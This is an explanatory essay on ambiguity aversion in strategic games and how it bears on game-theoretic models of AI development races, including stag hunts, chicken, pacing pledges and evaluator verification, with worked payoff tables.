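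Greiner (2016) provides evidence for one of the theory's odder predictions, that people fear moves their opponent would hardly ever make. According to Kelsey and le Roux's summary, one player in his bargaining experiments proposed how to divide some money. Letting the other player reject a fair offer changed what proposers did, even though nobody rejected an equal split. The result held across different games and groups of subjects.

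Ivanov (2011) reached a less favourable conclusion. He used choices in a series of games to classify people by their attitudes to risk and ambiguity and by whether they thought strategically. Kelsey and le Roux give these shares:

| | Averse | Neutral | Loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 22% | 46% | 32% |
| Risk | 62% | 36% | 2% |

If these figures are typical, much of the caution in other experiments could be risk aversion. Ivanov attributes the small number of ambiguity-averse players to some subjects trying to maximise the joint payoff, which can look like a taste for ambiguity. Generosity can therefore hide ambiguity aversion as well as be mistaken for it. Eichberger and colleagues also report, from a preliminary check of their games, that altruism and a dislike of inequality would have made subjects less cautious.

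### People and urns

In both experiments, Kelsey and le Roux alternated the games with bets on an urn like Ellsberg's. The larger experiment used balls marked with letters instead of colours, because some subjects in the coordination experiment had bet on blue simply because they liked it. When all three letters paid 100, 73% of the 181 subjects bet on the one with known odds, but when that letter paid 95, 74% bet on one of the others. Subjects who chose cautiously in the games were, if anything, slightly less likely to bet on the letter with known odds. Kelsey and le Roux conclude that ambiguity matters more when it comes from other people than from chance.

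A plausible reason for such a difference is that someone who knows nothing about the mix of two colours can treat them as equally likely. There is rarely reason to treat an opponent's three actions that way, because some of them make more sense than others.

But the comparison is flawed because the safe action in the games usually paid a fixed amount, while a bet at known odds still lost two times out of three. Someone who disliked risk but did not mind ambiguity would take the fixed amount in the games and give up the known odds as soon as that bet paid less. The majority choices fit this pattern, so the overall percentages are weak evidence that ambiguity matters more in games. Individual choices were more mixed. Of the 133 people who bet at known odds when all three letters paid 100, 68 switched at 95 and 21 never switched.

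The method of payment may also have made people look less ambiguity-averse in the urn rounds. Experimenters often pay for one decision, chosen at random, to stop subjects from spreading their risks across rounds. According to *Randomize at your own Risk*, theorists have argued that this can make ambiguity aversion impossible to observe. If someone bets on black in one round and yellow in another, with the same urn and equal prizes, the random choice of which round to pay hedges the bets like a coin toss. Kelsey and le Roux paid for one urn round and one game round, each chosen at random. Hedging this way is harder in the games, because the payoffs and the opponent's incentives change from round to round.

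Nearly all of these subjects decided alone, whereas firms and governments usually decide in groups. Kelsey and le Roux cite two experiments with conflicting results on whether this matters. Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2012) found that groups, and individuals who had talked with others, were more likely to be neutral towards ambiguity. Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007) found that pairs deciding together were still averse to it, and would pay less for a gamble than the average of their separate offers. Both experiments used gambles, so neither measured how a group responds to doubts about an opponent.

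## How AI developers respond to each other in race models

Companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI have to guess how fast and how carefully their rivals will work. Restraint means developing more slowly, or spending more on safety, than would be best for the developer alone. Doubt about a rival affects a developer differently depending on whether the rival's restraint makes the developer's own restraint more worthwhile (a complement, as in the stag hunt) or less worthwhile (a substitute, as in chicken).

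Recent models of AI races differ on how developers respond to each other, partly because developers choose a speed in one model, a budget in another and a launch date in others.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. People who favour racing to AGI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this argument and rejects it.

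The best argument for this view is that the winner gains a great deal and the loser can do nothing about it afterwards. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two people who make this argument, then disagrees with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, so both sides would be tempted to break any treaty. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligent AI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

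In the essay's model, each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligent AI. If at least one side does, the winner may lose control of it, which is a catastrophe for both. If the winner keeps control, it gains as much as the other side loses. Suppose this gain is 10, each side loses 90 in a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to win if both race. The table shows one side's payoffs at two levels of risk, and also in a case that is not in the essay, where the risk is higher when both race.

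| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race | Gain from holding back if the rival does | Gain from holding back if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | −5 | −9.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | 10 | −8 |
| 5% if one races, 25% if both do | 0 | 5 | −14 | −22.5 | −5 | 8.5 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, racing alone is worse than neither side racing, so the game is a stag hunt and a mutual pause is an equilibrium. The game changes at 10%, which is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe. The loss from being beaten does not affect this threshold. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

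The threshold depends heavily on what winning is worth. One reader of the essay objects that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, and that a leader may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If the two stakes were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the case for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma would be much stronger.

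In the essay's model, restraint is a complement at both levels of risk, because it removes the danger of a catastrophe only if both developers hold back. A rival's restraint therefore adds the risk times the loss from a catastrophe to the gain from one's own restraint (4.5 at a risk of 5% and 18 at 20%). *Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. But a race can be a prisoner's dilemma without developers responding to each other in this way. In the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the actions were substitutes, because a player lost less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator.

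The argument for modelling the race as a game of chicken is that rivalry itself creates much of the danger. Two developers trying to beat each other may cut corners that neither would cut without competition. If the risk is 5% when one side races and 25% when both do, a developer does better to race if it expects its rival to hold back, but to let the rival win if it expects the rival to race. Restraint is then a strategic substitute, meaning each side has less reason to hold back if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, letting a racing rival win is the better choice only if the risk when both race is above about 16%.

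A second racer could also add danger because its system might go wrong even if it lost the race. According to the essay, when the risk is high enough, this makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. For example, if the risk were 20% with one racer and 35% with two, holding back would be better by 10 if the rival held back and by 5.5 if the rival raced.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

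In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety spending lowers the risk of doom, their term for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to an article by UChicago Harris (2026). Two of the three economists work at Harris, the university's policy school.

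A much simpler model than theirs shows how a firm can gain by slowing down first. Two firms each decide what share of its budget to put into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed, and the risk of doom equals the share of its budget that the winner put into speed. If doom is avoided, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Otherwise, each gets −1. In equilibrium, both put 20% into speed and each expects a payoff of 0.20.

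If one firm commits to a share of 10%, the other's best response is to cut its own share to about 15.5%, because losing to a safer rival is less dangerous. The committed firm's expected payoff is then 0.22. It would be only 0.13 if the other firm stayed at 20%, so committing benefits the firm only because its rival responds. With three firms instead of two, the equilibrium share rises to 25%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competing firms raises both total speed and the risk that AGI brings doom when it arrives.

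They identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose success gives the winner a payoff of 10, doom gives every firm a payoff of −30, and the risk of doom is 30%. The expected payoff from reaching AGI is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A firm that could stop the race by dropping out would do so and get 0. But if another firm is certain to reach AGI, dropping out has an expected payoff of −9, while racing with an even chance of winning has an expected payoff of −5.5. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

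The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power or other resources. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety.

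### When one firm is ahead

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot influence. There is no danger while the more capable of the two AI systems is within the limit that safety research can handle, called the safety threshold. Beyond that limit, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment.

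A firm with capability A earns profits at a rate of e^(aA − bB) when its rival's capability is B, with a greater than b. Its profits therefore rise with its own capability, fall with its rival's, and rise if both advance together. If the rate of disasters beyond the threshold is a constant h, the outcome depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1:

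- If h is below 0.5, always racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level at the threshold will not keep to it.
- If h is between 0.5 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both race and another in which level firms both advance only as fast as safety research.
- If h is above 1, the second equilibrium remains, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

(These equilibria are Markov perfect, which means that each firm bases its choices only on the current state of the race. When h varies with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

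To see whether restraint is a complement here, suppose each firm must either race forever or keep pace with safety research forever. The table shows what a firm would earn, relative to its current profits, when h is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. The firm starts at the safety threshold, either level with its rival or too far ahead for the rival to catch up in any period that matters.

| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
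|---|---|---|
| Level firm paces itself | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Level firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |
| Firm far ahead paces itself | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Firm far ahead races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

When firms are equally capable, restraint is a strategic complement, meaning that each firm has more reason to slow down if its rival does too. Slowing down lowers a firm's payoff by about 0.02 if its rival also slows down and by about 0.09 if the rival races. The loss is larger in the second case because the firm falls behind without making anyone safer, since the danger depends only on the more capable system, which is then the rival's.

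A firm far ahead loses 0.017 by pacing itself if its rival does the same and about 0.011 if the rival races, so the rival's restraint makes the leader's restraint slightly less attractive. A lead over a slow rival keeps its value for longer, so the leader has more reason to extend it. Fudenberg and Koh use the same reasoning to explain why the follower races in the pacing equilibrium. If it slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait for it.

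When speeds are fixed, two firms that are level in the race face a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is slightly better than pacing even against a rival that paces itself. If they can change speed, both can still hold back, because a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race as well, which leaves it with a payoff of about 0.345 instead of 0.400. This threat works like grim trigger in the repeated dilemma, although it is weaker if firms learn about each other's progress late.

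Racing remains an equilibrium in the middle range because a firm cannot end the race if it alone slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing and the firm has to race again. Its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing throughout.

When h is above 1, a leader at the threshold gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival always races, because the leader's system determines the danger and slowing down avoids some of the risk. This resembles the outcome in chicken where one driver brakes and the other drives on, except that in the pacing equilibrium the follower also slows down once it has caught up.

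Even in the pacing equilibrium, the firms may race if they are already too far beyond the safety threshold, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. In the example with h = 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a delay over which discounting reduces a payoff by 31%. A long-running race may therefore be harder to slow down than a new one.

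Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. If firms could speed up safety research themselves and share the results, their spending on it would be a contribution to a public good. Safety spending could then be a strategic substitute (each firm spends less when others spend more), even though slowing down is a strategic complement (each firm is more willing to slow down when others do).

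### Choosing when to deploy

Tan examines a later stage, when two countries can each deploy AGI and the first to do so takes the whole prize. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter them. Suppose that AGI has a value of V if it is safe, that it is safe with probability 0.8, and that deploying it costs 10. If it is unsafe, each country loses 100. The expected payoffs are

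leader: 0.8V − 20 − 10

follower: −20.

Both include the expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe, so it makes no difference to whether a country would rather lead or follow. Leading is better as soon as V is above 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region, since each country rushes to deploy AGI there although it expects to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe cost 200 instead of 100, the region would extend to 62.5. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the region does widen.)

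This argument assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that both could wait and get 0, and that each is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy. When V is 20, the payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 |
| Deploy | −14 | −17 |

The game is now a stag hunt. Waiting is better than deploying by 14 if the rival waits and worse by 3 if the rival deploys. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the advantage to 34 and leaves the disadvantage at 3. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a country that expects its rival to wait a much stronger reason to wait too, but it does not deter a country that is sure its rival will deploy.

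Tan leaves out mutual waiting because he considers a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which countries decide before the race whether to cooperate. Their game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because the models assume different expectations about the rival.

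Countries can also leave the suicide region if the loser gets part of the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise the prize value at which countries rush to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together. A penalty of 200 for deploying an unsafe system would have the same effect, but Tan accepts that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

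A country may believe that it would deploy AGI more safely than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.6, deploying first also reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 20. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Because of it, those who fear a catastrophe most may deploy earliest. The premium also weakens the case for modelling the race as a game of chicken, in which each developer must believe that its own entry would make the race much more dangerous. Better safety work by the rival would shrink the premium and make waiting more attractive, so one side's safety improvements and the other's delay in launching are still complements.

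Launch dates can also be substitutes, because waiting lets a firm learn from its rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can launch an AI product now or test it privately and decide in the next period. A firm that launches first gets a larger market share. It can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, but it has to pay for part of the harm already done. The two products are often both safe or both unsafe because they rely on similar technology.

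A rival's launch gives a firm a reason to launch too, because it has lost its chance of a head start, and a reason to wait, because the launch will show whether this kind of product is safe. Choi and colleagues find that if private testing reveals more than the rival's experience would, the rival's launch makes the firm more eager to launch, so waiting is a complement. Both firms may then launch too early only because each expects the other to. If private tests reveal little and the products are very similar, waiting can be a substitute, because each firm would rather let the other take the risk.

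In the second case, waiting is not always cooperative. Choi and colleagues find that the firms' joint profit can be highest if both launch immediately, while competition leads one or both to wait. As the probability that a product is unsafe rises, firms in their model go from launching too early to launching too late, and then to not launching at all, which is the right choice at that level of risk. However, Choi and colleagues judge these decisions by the firms' joint profit. When an accident would greatly harm the public, society can be better off if both firms wait.

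### People and language models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simple race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

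The player in front won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the smaller payoffs from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and give its payoffs in full. Unsafe paid 1.4 more than Safe in every round, whatever the other player did. Any reason to match the other player therefore came from the prize and the risk of a setback. These are the expected payoffs if each player makes the same choice throughout a nine-round race:

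| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only you Unsafe | Only the rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, this simplified game is a stag hunt, so each player's best response is to copy the rival. In the actual game, players could also choose Unsafe in some rounds and Safe in others. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and it carried a setback risk of only 10% even in the riskiest group. Mutual safety was therefore stable only if players expected their rivals to respond to Unsafe choices.

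Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people chose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

A further exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher after a rival had chosen it, with other factors held constant. This fits a game of complements, but because the analysis was exploratory, a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

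The evidence that people became unsafe when they fell behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). The estimates also suggest the opposite pattern for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, who were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were further ahead.

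The experiment also left out the shared danger that is central to most of the models. A player's Unsafe choices could make the rival lose the prize but could not cause the rival a setback. The results therefore apply only to competition for a prize, and people might respond differently if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races with two to five players and found no common way of responding to rivals. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could differ in how they reacted to a rival's last choice and to being ahead or behind. In the larger races, the link between a player's position and its Unsafe choices varied with the model and the personality given in its instructions. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less safe.

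These choices may also be poor evidence of strategy. Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Some models changed their later choices when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or renamed the two options, although neither change altered the game.

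## What ambiguity aversion would change in an AI race

Doubt about a rival should make pessimistic developers race less if restraint is a strategic substitute and more if it is a strategic complement. No published paper appears to apply equilibrium under ambiguity to a race between AI developers. The closest work either models AI races with ordinary probabilities or studies ambiguity-averse firms in other races. The calculations below are therefore illustrations with invented payoffs, not estimates of how real companies would behave.

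### Two races with the same threshold

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows one developer's payoffs in two versions of the race.

| | Chicken: rival restrains | Chicken: rival races | Stag hunt: rival restrains | Stag hunt: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 5 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

In the chicken version, a disaster is likely if both developers race, so each would rather hold back and lose if its rival is racing. In the stag hunt, both do best if both hold back, but if only one holds back, its rival gains power over it.

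Take a pure pessimist (α = 0) whose best estimate is that the rival will hold back. By the test for games with two actions, she values restraint above racing by

(1 − δ)(3 − 5) + δ(1 + 5) = 8δ − 2 in chicken, and

(1 − δ)(3 − 2) + δ(−3 − 0) = 1 − 4δ in the stag hunt.

Both expressions are zero at δ = 0.25. Both developers hold back in chicken once δ is at least 0.25, but both race in the stag hunt once δ exceeds 0.25. Two developers with a δ of 0.4 would therefore behave in opposite ways in the two races.

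In the stag hunt, the doubt reduces the developers' joint payoff from 6 to 0. In chicken, mutual restraint gives them 6 in total, but so does an outcome in which one races and the other yields. The doubt therefore raises their total only compared with the symmetric equilibrium without ambiguity, in which each holds back with probability 3/4, both race one time in 16, and the expected total is 5.

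*Against racing to AGI* grants that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but calls that assumption implausible. A pessimist in the stag hunt needs far less than certainty to race. Even if she expects the opponent to show restraint, she races when her distrust of that expectation exceeds one quarter.

Ambiguity about the rival makes no difference if the rival's racing is equally disastrous whatever the developer does. If a racing rival brings a payoff of −100 either way, the comparison between holding back and racing reduces to (1 − δ)(R − T), and δ cannot change its sign. The developer therefore makes the same choice as it would beside a rival known to be cautious, except at δ = 1, where it is indifferent. The shared loss also cancels out in Tan's model. He argues that this "cancellation effect" would hold in a race with more than two players but leaves the formal treatment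 to later work.

The same test applies to the payoffs used earlier to classify AI races:

| Race | Gain from restraint if the rival restrains | Gain from restraint if the rival races | A pessimist who expects restraint restrains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk of catastrophe | −5 | −9.5 | never |
| 20% risk | 10 | −8 | δ is at most 0.56 |
| 5% risk if one races, 25% if both do | −5 | 8.5 | δ is at least 0.37 |
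| Two countries that can deploy or wait, catastrophe costs 100 | 14 | −3 | δ is at most 0.82 |
| The same, catastrophe costs 200 | 34 | −3 | δ is at most 0.92 |

The last two rows show that a worse catastrophe lets a country that expects its rival to wait put up with more doubt.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

A developer can also be unsure how dangerous the technology is, and this doubt can have the opposite effect. In the race with a gain of 10 from winning and a loss of 90 from a catastrophe, racing is dominant when the risk is below 10%. Suppose nobody knows the risk, but everyone agrees it lies between 2% and 16%. A developer that uses the midpoint, 9%, expects to gain 1 by racing against a cautious rival, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that follows the maxmin rule judges every option at 16%, where it expects to lose 6 by racing against a cautious rival.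 The race is then a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is possible.

Fear of the technology gives a developer a reason to hold back if its rival does, but fear that the rival won't can outweigh that reason. At a risk of 16%, the developer gains 6 by holding back when its rival does and loses 8.4 by holding back alone, so restraint lasts only while δ is at most 0.42.

This assumes that the developer worries about its own system as much as about its rival's. If it accepts 16% as the limit for its own system but fears that the rival's could have a 50% risk, it loses 22 instead of 8.4 by holding back alone, and the highest tolerable δ falls to 0.21. Doubt about how careful a rival is therefore has a similar effect to doubt about what the rival will do, and Tan's saviour premium increases with this doubt.

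The closest published analysis of a race between ambiguity-averse players is about business investment, not AI. *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?* (Hellmann and Thijssen, 2018) studies two firms that can each make an irreversible investment, where the first to invest gains an advantage. The firms know only that the market's growth rate lies in some range, and they judge each option by its worst case.

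The main finding is that the worst case depends on the firm's role. It is slow growth for a firm that invests second, but it may be fast growth for a firm that invests first, because fast growth brings its competitor into the market sooner.

A small example shows how this can weaken the incentive to race. Investing costs 5. If growth is slow, the market is worth 10 to a single firm but only 4 to each of two, so the second firm stays out and the leader nets 5. If growth is fast, the market is worth 8 to each of two firms, so the second firm enters and each nets 3. A firm that is sure of slow growth therefore gains 5 by going first instead of second. An ambiguity-averse firm values each option by its worst case, which is 3 for going first (if growth is fast) and 0 for going second (if growth is slow), so it sees an advantage of only 3.

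Hellmann and Thijssen prove more generally that firms rush to invest under a narrower set of conditions with ambiguity than they would if both were certain of the lowest growth rate. They also find that the firm with lower investment costs can become more valuable as ambiguity increases, and that a firm that faces no ambiguity can benefit from its rival's ambiguity.

Hellmann and Thijssen's model only partly fits an AI race. A company that launches first may well fear that rapid progress will let others catch up, which would give it less reason to hurry. But in the model, an early investment harms only the competitor and carries no risk of a shared catastrophe, and the firms never learn more about the growth rate.

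### What models with ordinary probabilities find

Research on information in AI races began with a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers trade safety for speed. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), they warned of an information hazard, in which developers that know too much about each other's progress may cut back on safety and make a catastrophe more likely.

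Later work found that the warning holds only under some conditions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or publicly known. If capabilities are disclosed, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice much of their safety to win. Public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory.

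They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the eventual winner. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost.

In these results, disclosure matters because it changes what a state believes about its rival's strength. The results do not depend on states disliking unknown odds. For an ambiguity-averse state, disclosure can also matter because it makes an existing belief firmer.

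Roussel and colleagues consider a different doubt, about whether artificial superintelligence is feasible at all. Two states each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause and remove the risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. Depending on C and on the gap in capability, there are four possibilities:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
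- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both prefer a mutual pause but would race if they expected the other to.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their parameter σ represents technological uncertainty, and they find that raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 widens the range in which a pause is rational. Under their formulas, a mutual pause between two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race is stable if C is at least 1.59 when σ is 0.1, and at least 0.76 when σ is 0.2.

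But the label is misleading, because in the formulas one of the two states always wins, even if both pause, so nobody ever finds that superintelligence is impossible. The parameter σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when it is 0.2. More luck makes racing less rewarding, much as lower decisiveness does in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model.

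This kind of uncertainty also lets a state keep pausing despite greater doubt about its rival. Suppose C is 2, which puts both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 in the Trust world. A pure pessimist who expects the other state to pause will also pause as long as δ is no higher than 0.21 when σ is 0.1, or 0.94 when σ is 0.2. More uncertainty can therefore increase or reduce restraint, depending on whether states are unsure who would win or unsure what the other will do.

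Roussel and colleagues conjecture, in line with the 2016 paper, that uncertainty about the size of the capability gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they do not analyse this uncertainty.

### Why verification can help or hurt

Verification lets one developer check what another is doing. It matters to an expected-utility maximiser only if it changes her probability estimate, but it can matter to an ambiguity-averse developer even if the estimate stays the same.

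Suppose a developer's best estimate, both before and after an inspection, is that her rival will hold back with probability 0.9. The inspection only makes her trust this estimate more, so her δ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The table shows how much better off a pure pessimist is with restraint than with racing.

| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.1 | No ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | −0.48 (race) | 0.24 (restrain) | 0.60 (restrain) |
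| Chicken | 0.96 (restrain) | −0.48 (race) | −1.20 (race) |

In the stag hunt, the inspection lets the developer hold back, but in chicken it removes the fear that kept the developer from exploiting a cautious rival. Disclosure can also reward aggression in chicken, because a developer that proves it will race gives its rival a reason to yield.

This is a weak argument for secrecy. It works only if developers are pessimists and the race resembles chicken, but most models of AI races treat restraint mainly as a strategic complement. In a stag hunt, secrecy would encourage the racing it was meant to prevent. Verification can also make an agreed penalty for racing credible. In the chicken race, a penalty of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice even when the rival is certain to hold back.

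### The pacing pledges of 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought he would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but considered an enforceable agreement very hard to reach.

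In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about the ability to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The count later passed 1,300. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the signatories wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

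Fudenberg and Koh report in their later paper on pacing that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call to slow down. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

Statements of this kind do little to reduce ambiguity. A company would truthfully say that it prefers a mutual slowdown in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann's objection to promises between hunters also applies, since even a company that intends to race gains if the others slow down (2 instead of 0 in the stag hunt above).

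Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its unreleased systems, are more informative. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to admitting them and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh show why such access matters in their pacing model, where a company's progress becomes visible to its rival only when it deploys a system, after a lag L. A company that breaks its word can race unnoticed for that long and keep the lead it builds. In the earlier example, with a disaster rate of 0.9 beyond the safety threshold, two companies that are level can sustain pacing only if L is at most 0.61. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. No lag is short enough if the rate is below 0.5, and pacing can survive any lag if the rate is 1 or more.

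Ambiguity makes the limits tighter. Suppose each firm chooses between racing from the start and pacing until it sees the other race. A pure pessimist expects the other to pace but fears that it is already racing in secret. With a disaster rate of 0.9, she values the two plans as follows:

| Lag | Gain from pacing if the rival paces | Loss from pacing if the rival races | Highest δ at which she paces |
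|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.076 | 0.06 |

Discounting reduces a payoff by 26% over a lag of 0.1. A shorter lag lowers the reward for cheating, which Fudenberg and Koh's own analysis covers, and also limits the harm to a firm that trusted a cheat. As the lag approaches zero, the firm can pace at almost any δ, because it would notice a race as soon as one began. An evaluator that also made the firm more confident in its estimate would lower δ.

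If Anthropic alone admits evaluators and shares what they find, that reduces its rivals' doubts about Anthropic but not Anthropic's doubts about them. In a stag hunt, those remaining doubts could still make Anthropic race. In chicken, its rivals would learn that they could safely race ahead. Matching pledges therefore matter more than the number of public endorsements, and a capable developer that makes no such pledge can keep everyone else's δ high.

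Evaluators may also report on the danger of the technology, and more precise information could make a developer less willing to pause. The developer that feared a risk between 2% and 16% was willing to join a mutual pause. If evaluators established that the risk was 9%, racing would again be its best choice whatever the rival did. That might be bad for everyone else, because the developer's payoffs do not include their losses.

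Another drawback of faster news in *Racing to Ruin* is that each firm would like the other to stop first. Firms in the model advance at full speed until they stop for good, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if news travels too slowly. If it travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop, and the expected overshoot beyond a benchmark level of technology shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

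Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. This type is the opposite of Kreps and colleagues' tit-for-tat player, whom others hope to meet. If each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If confidence is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If confidence is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

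At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium before a further increase restores it. When detection is quick, a firm loses little by continuing until it has verified that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops early. Pledging to slow down once others have done so encourages this waiting, and pledging to slow down on a fixed date would avoid some of it.

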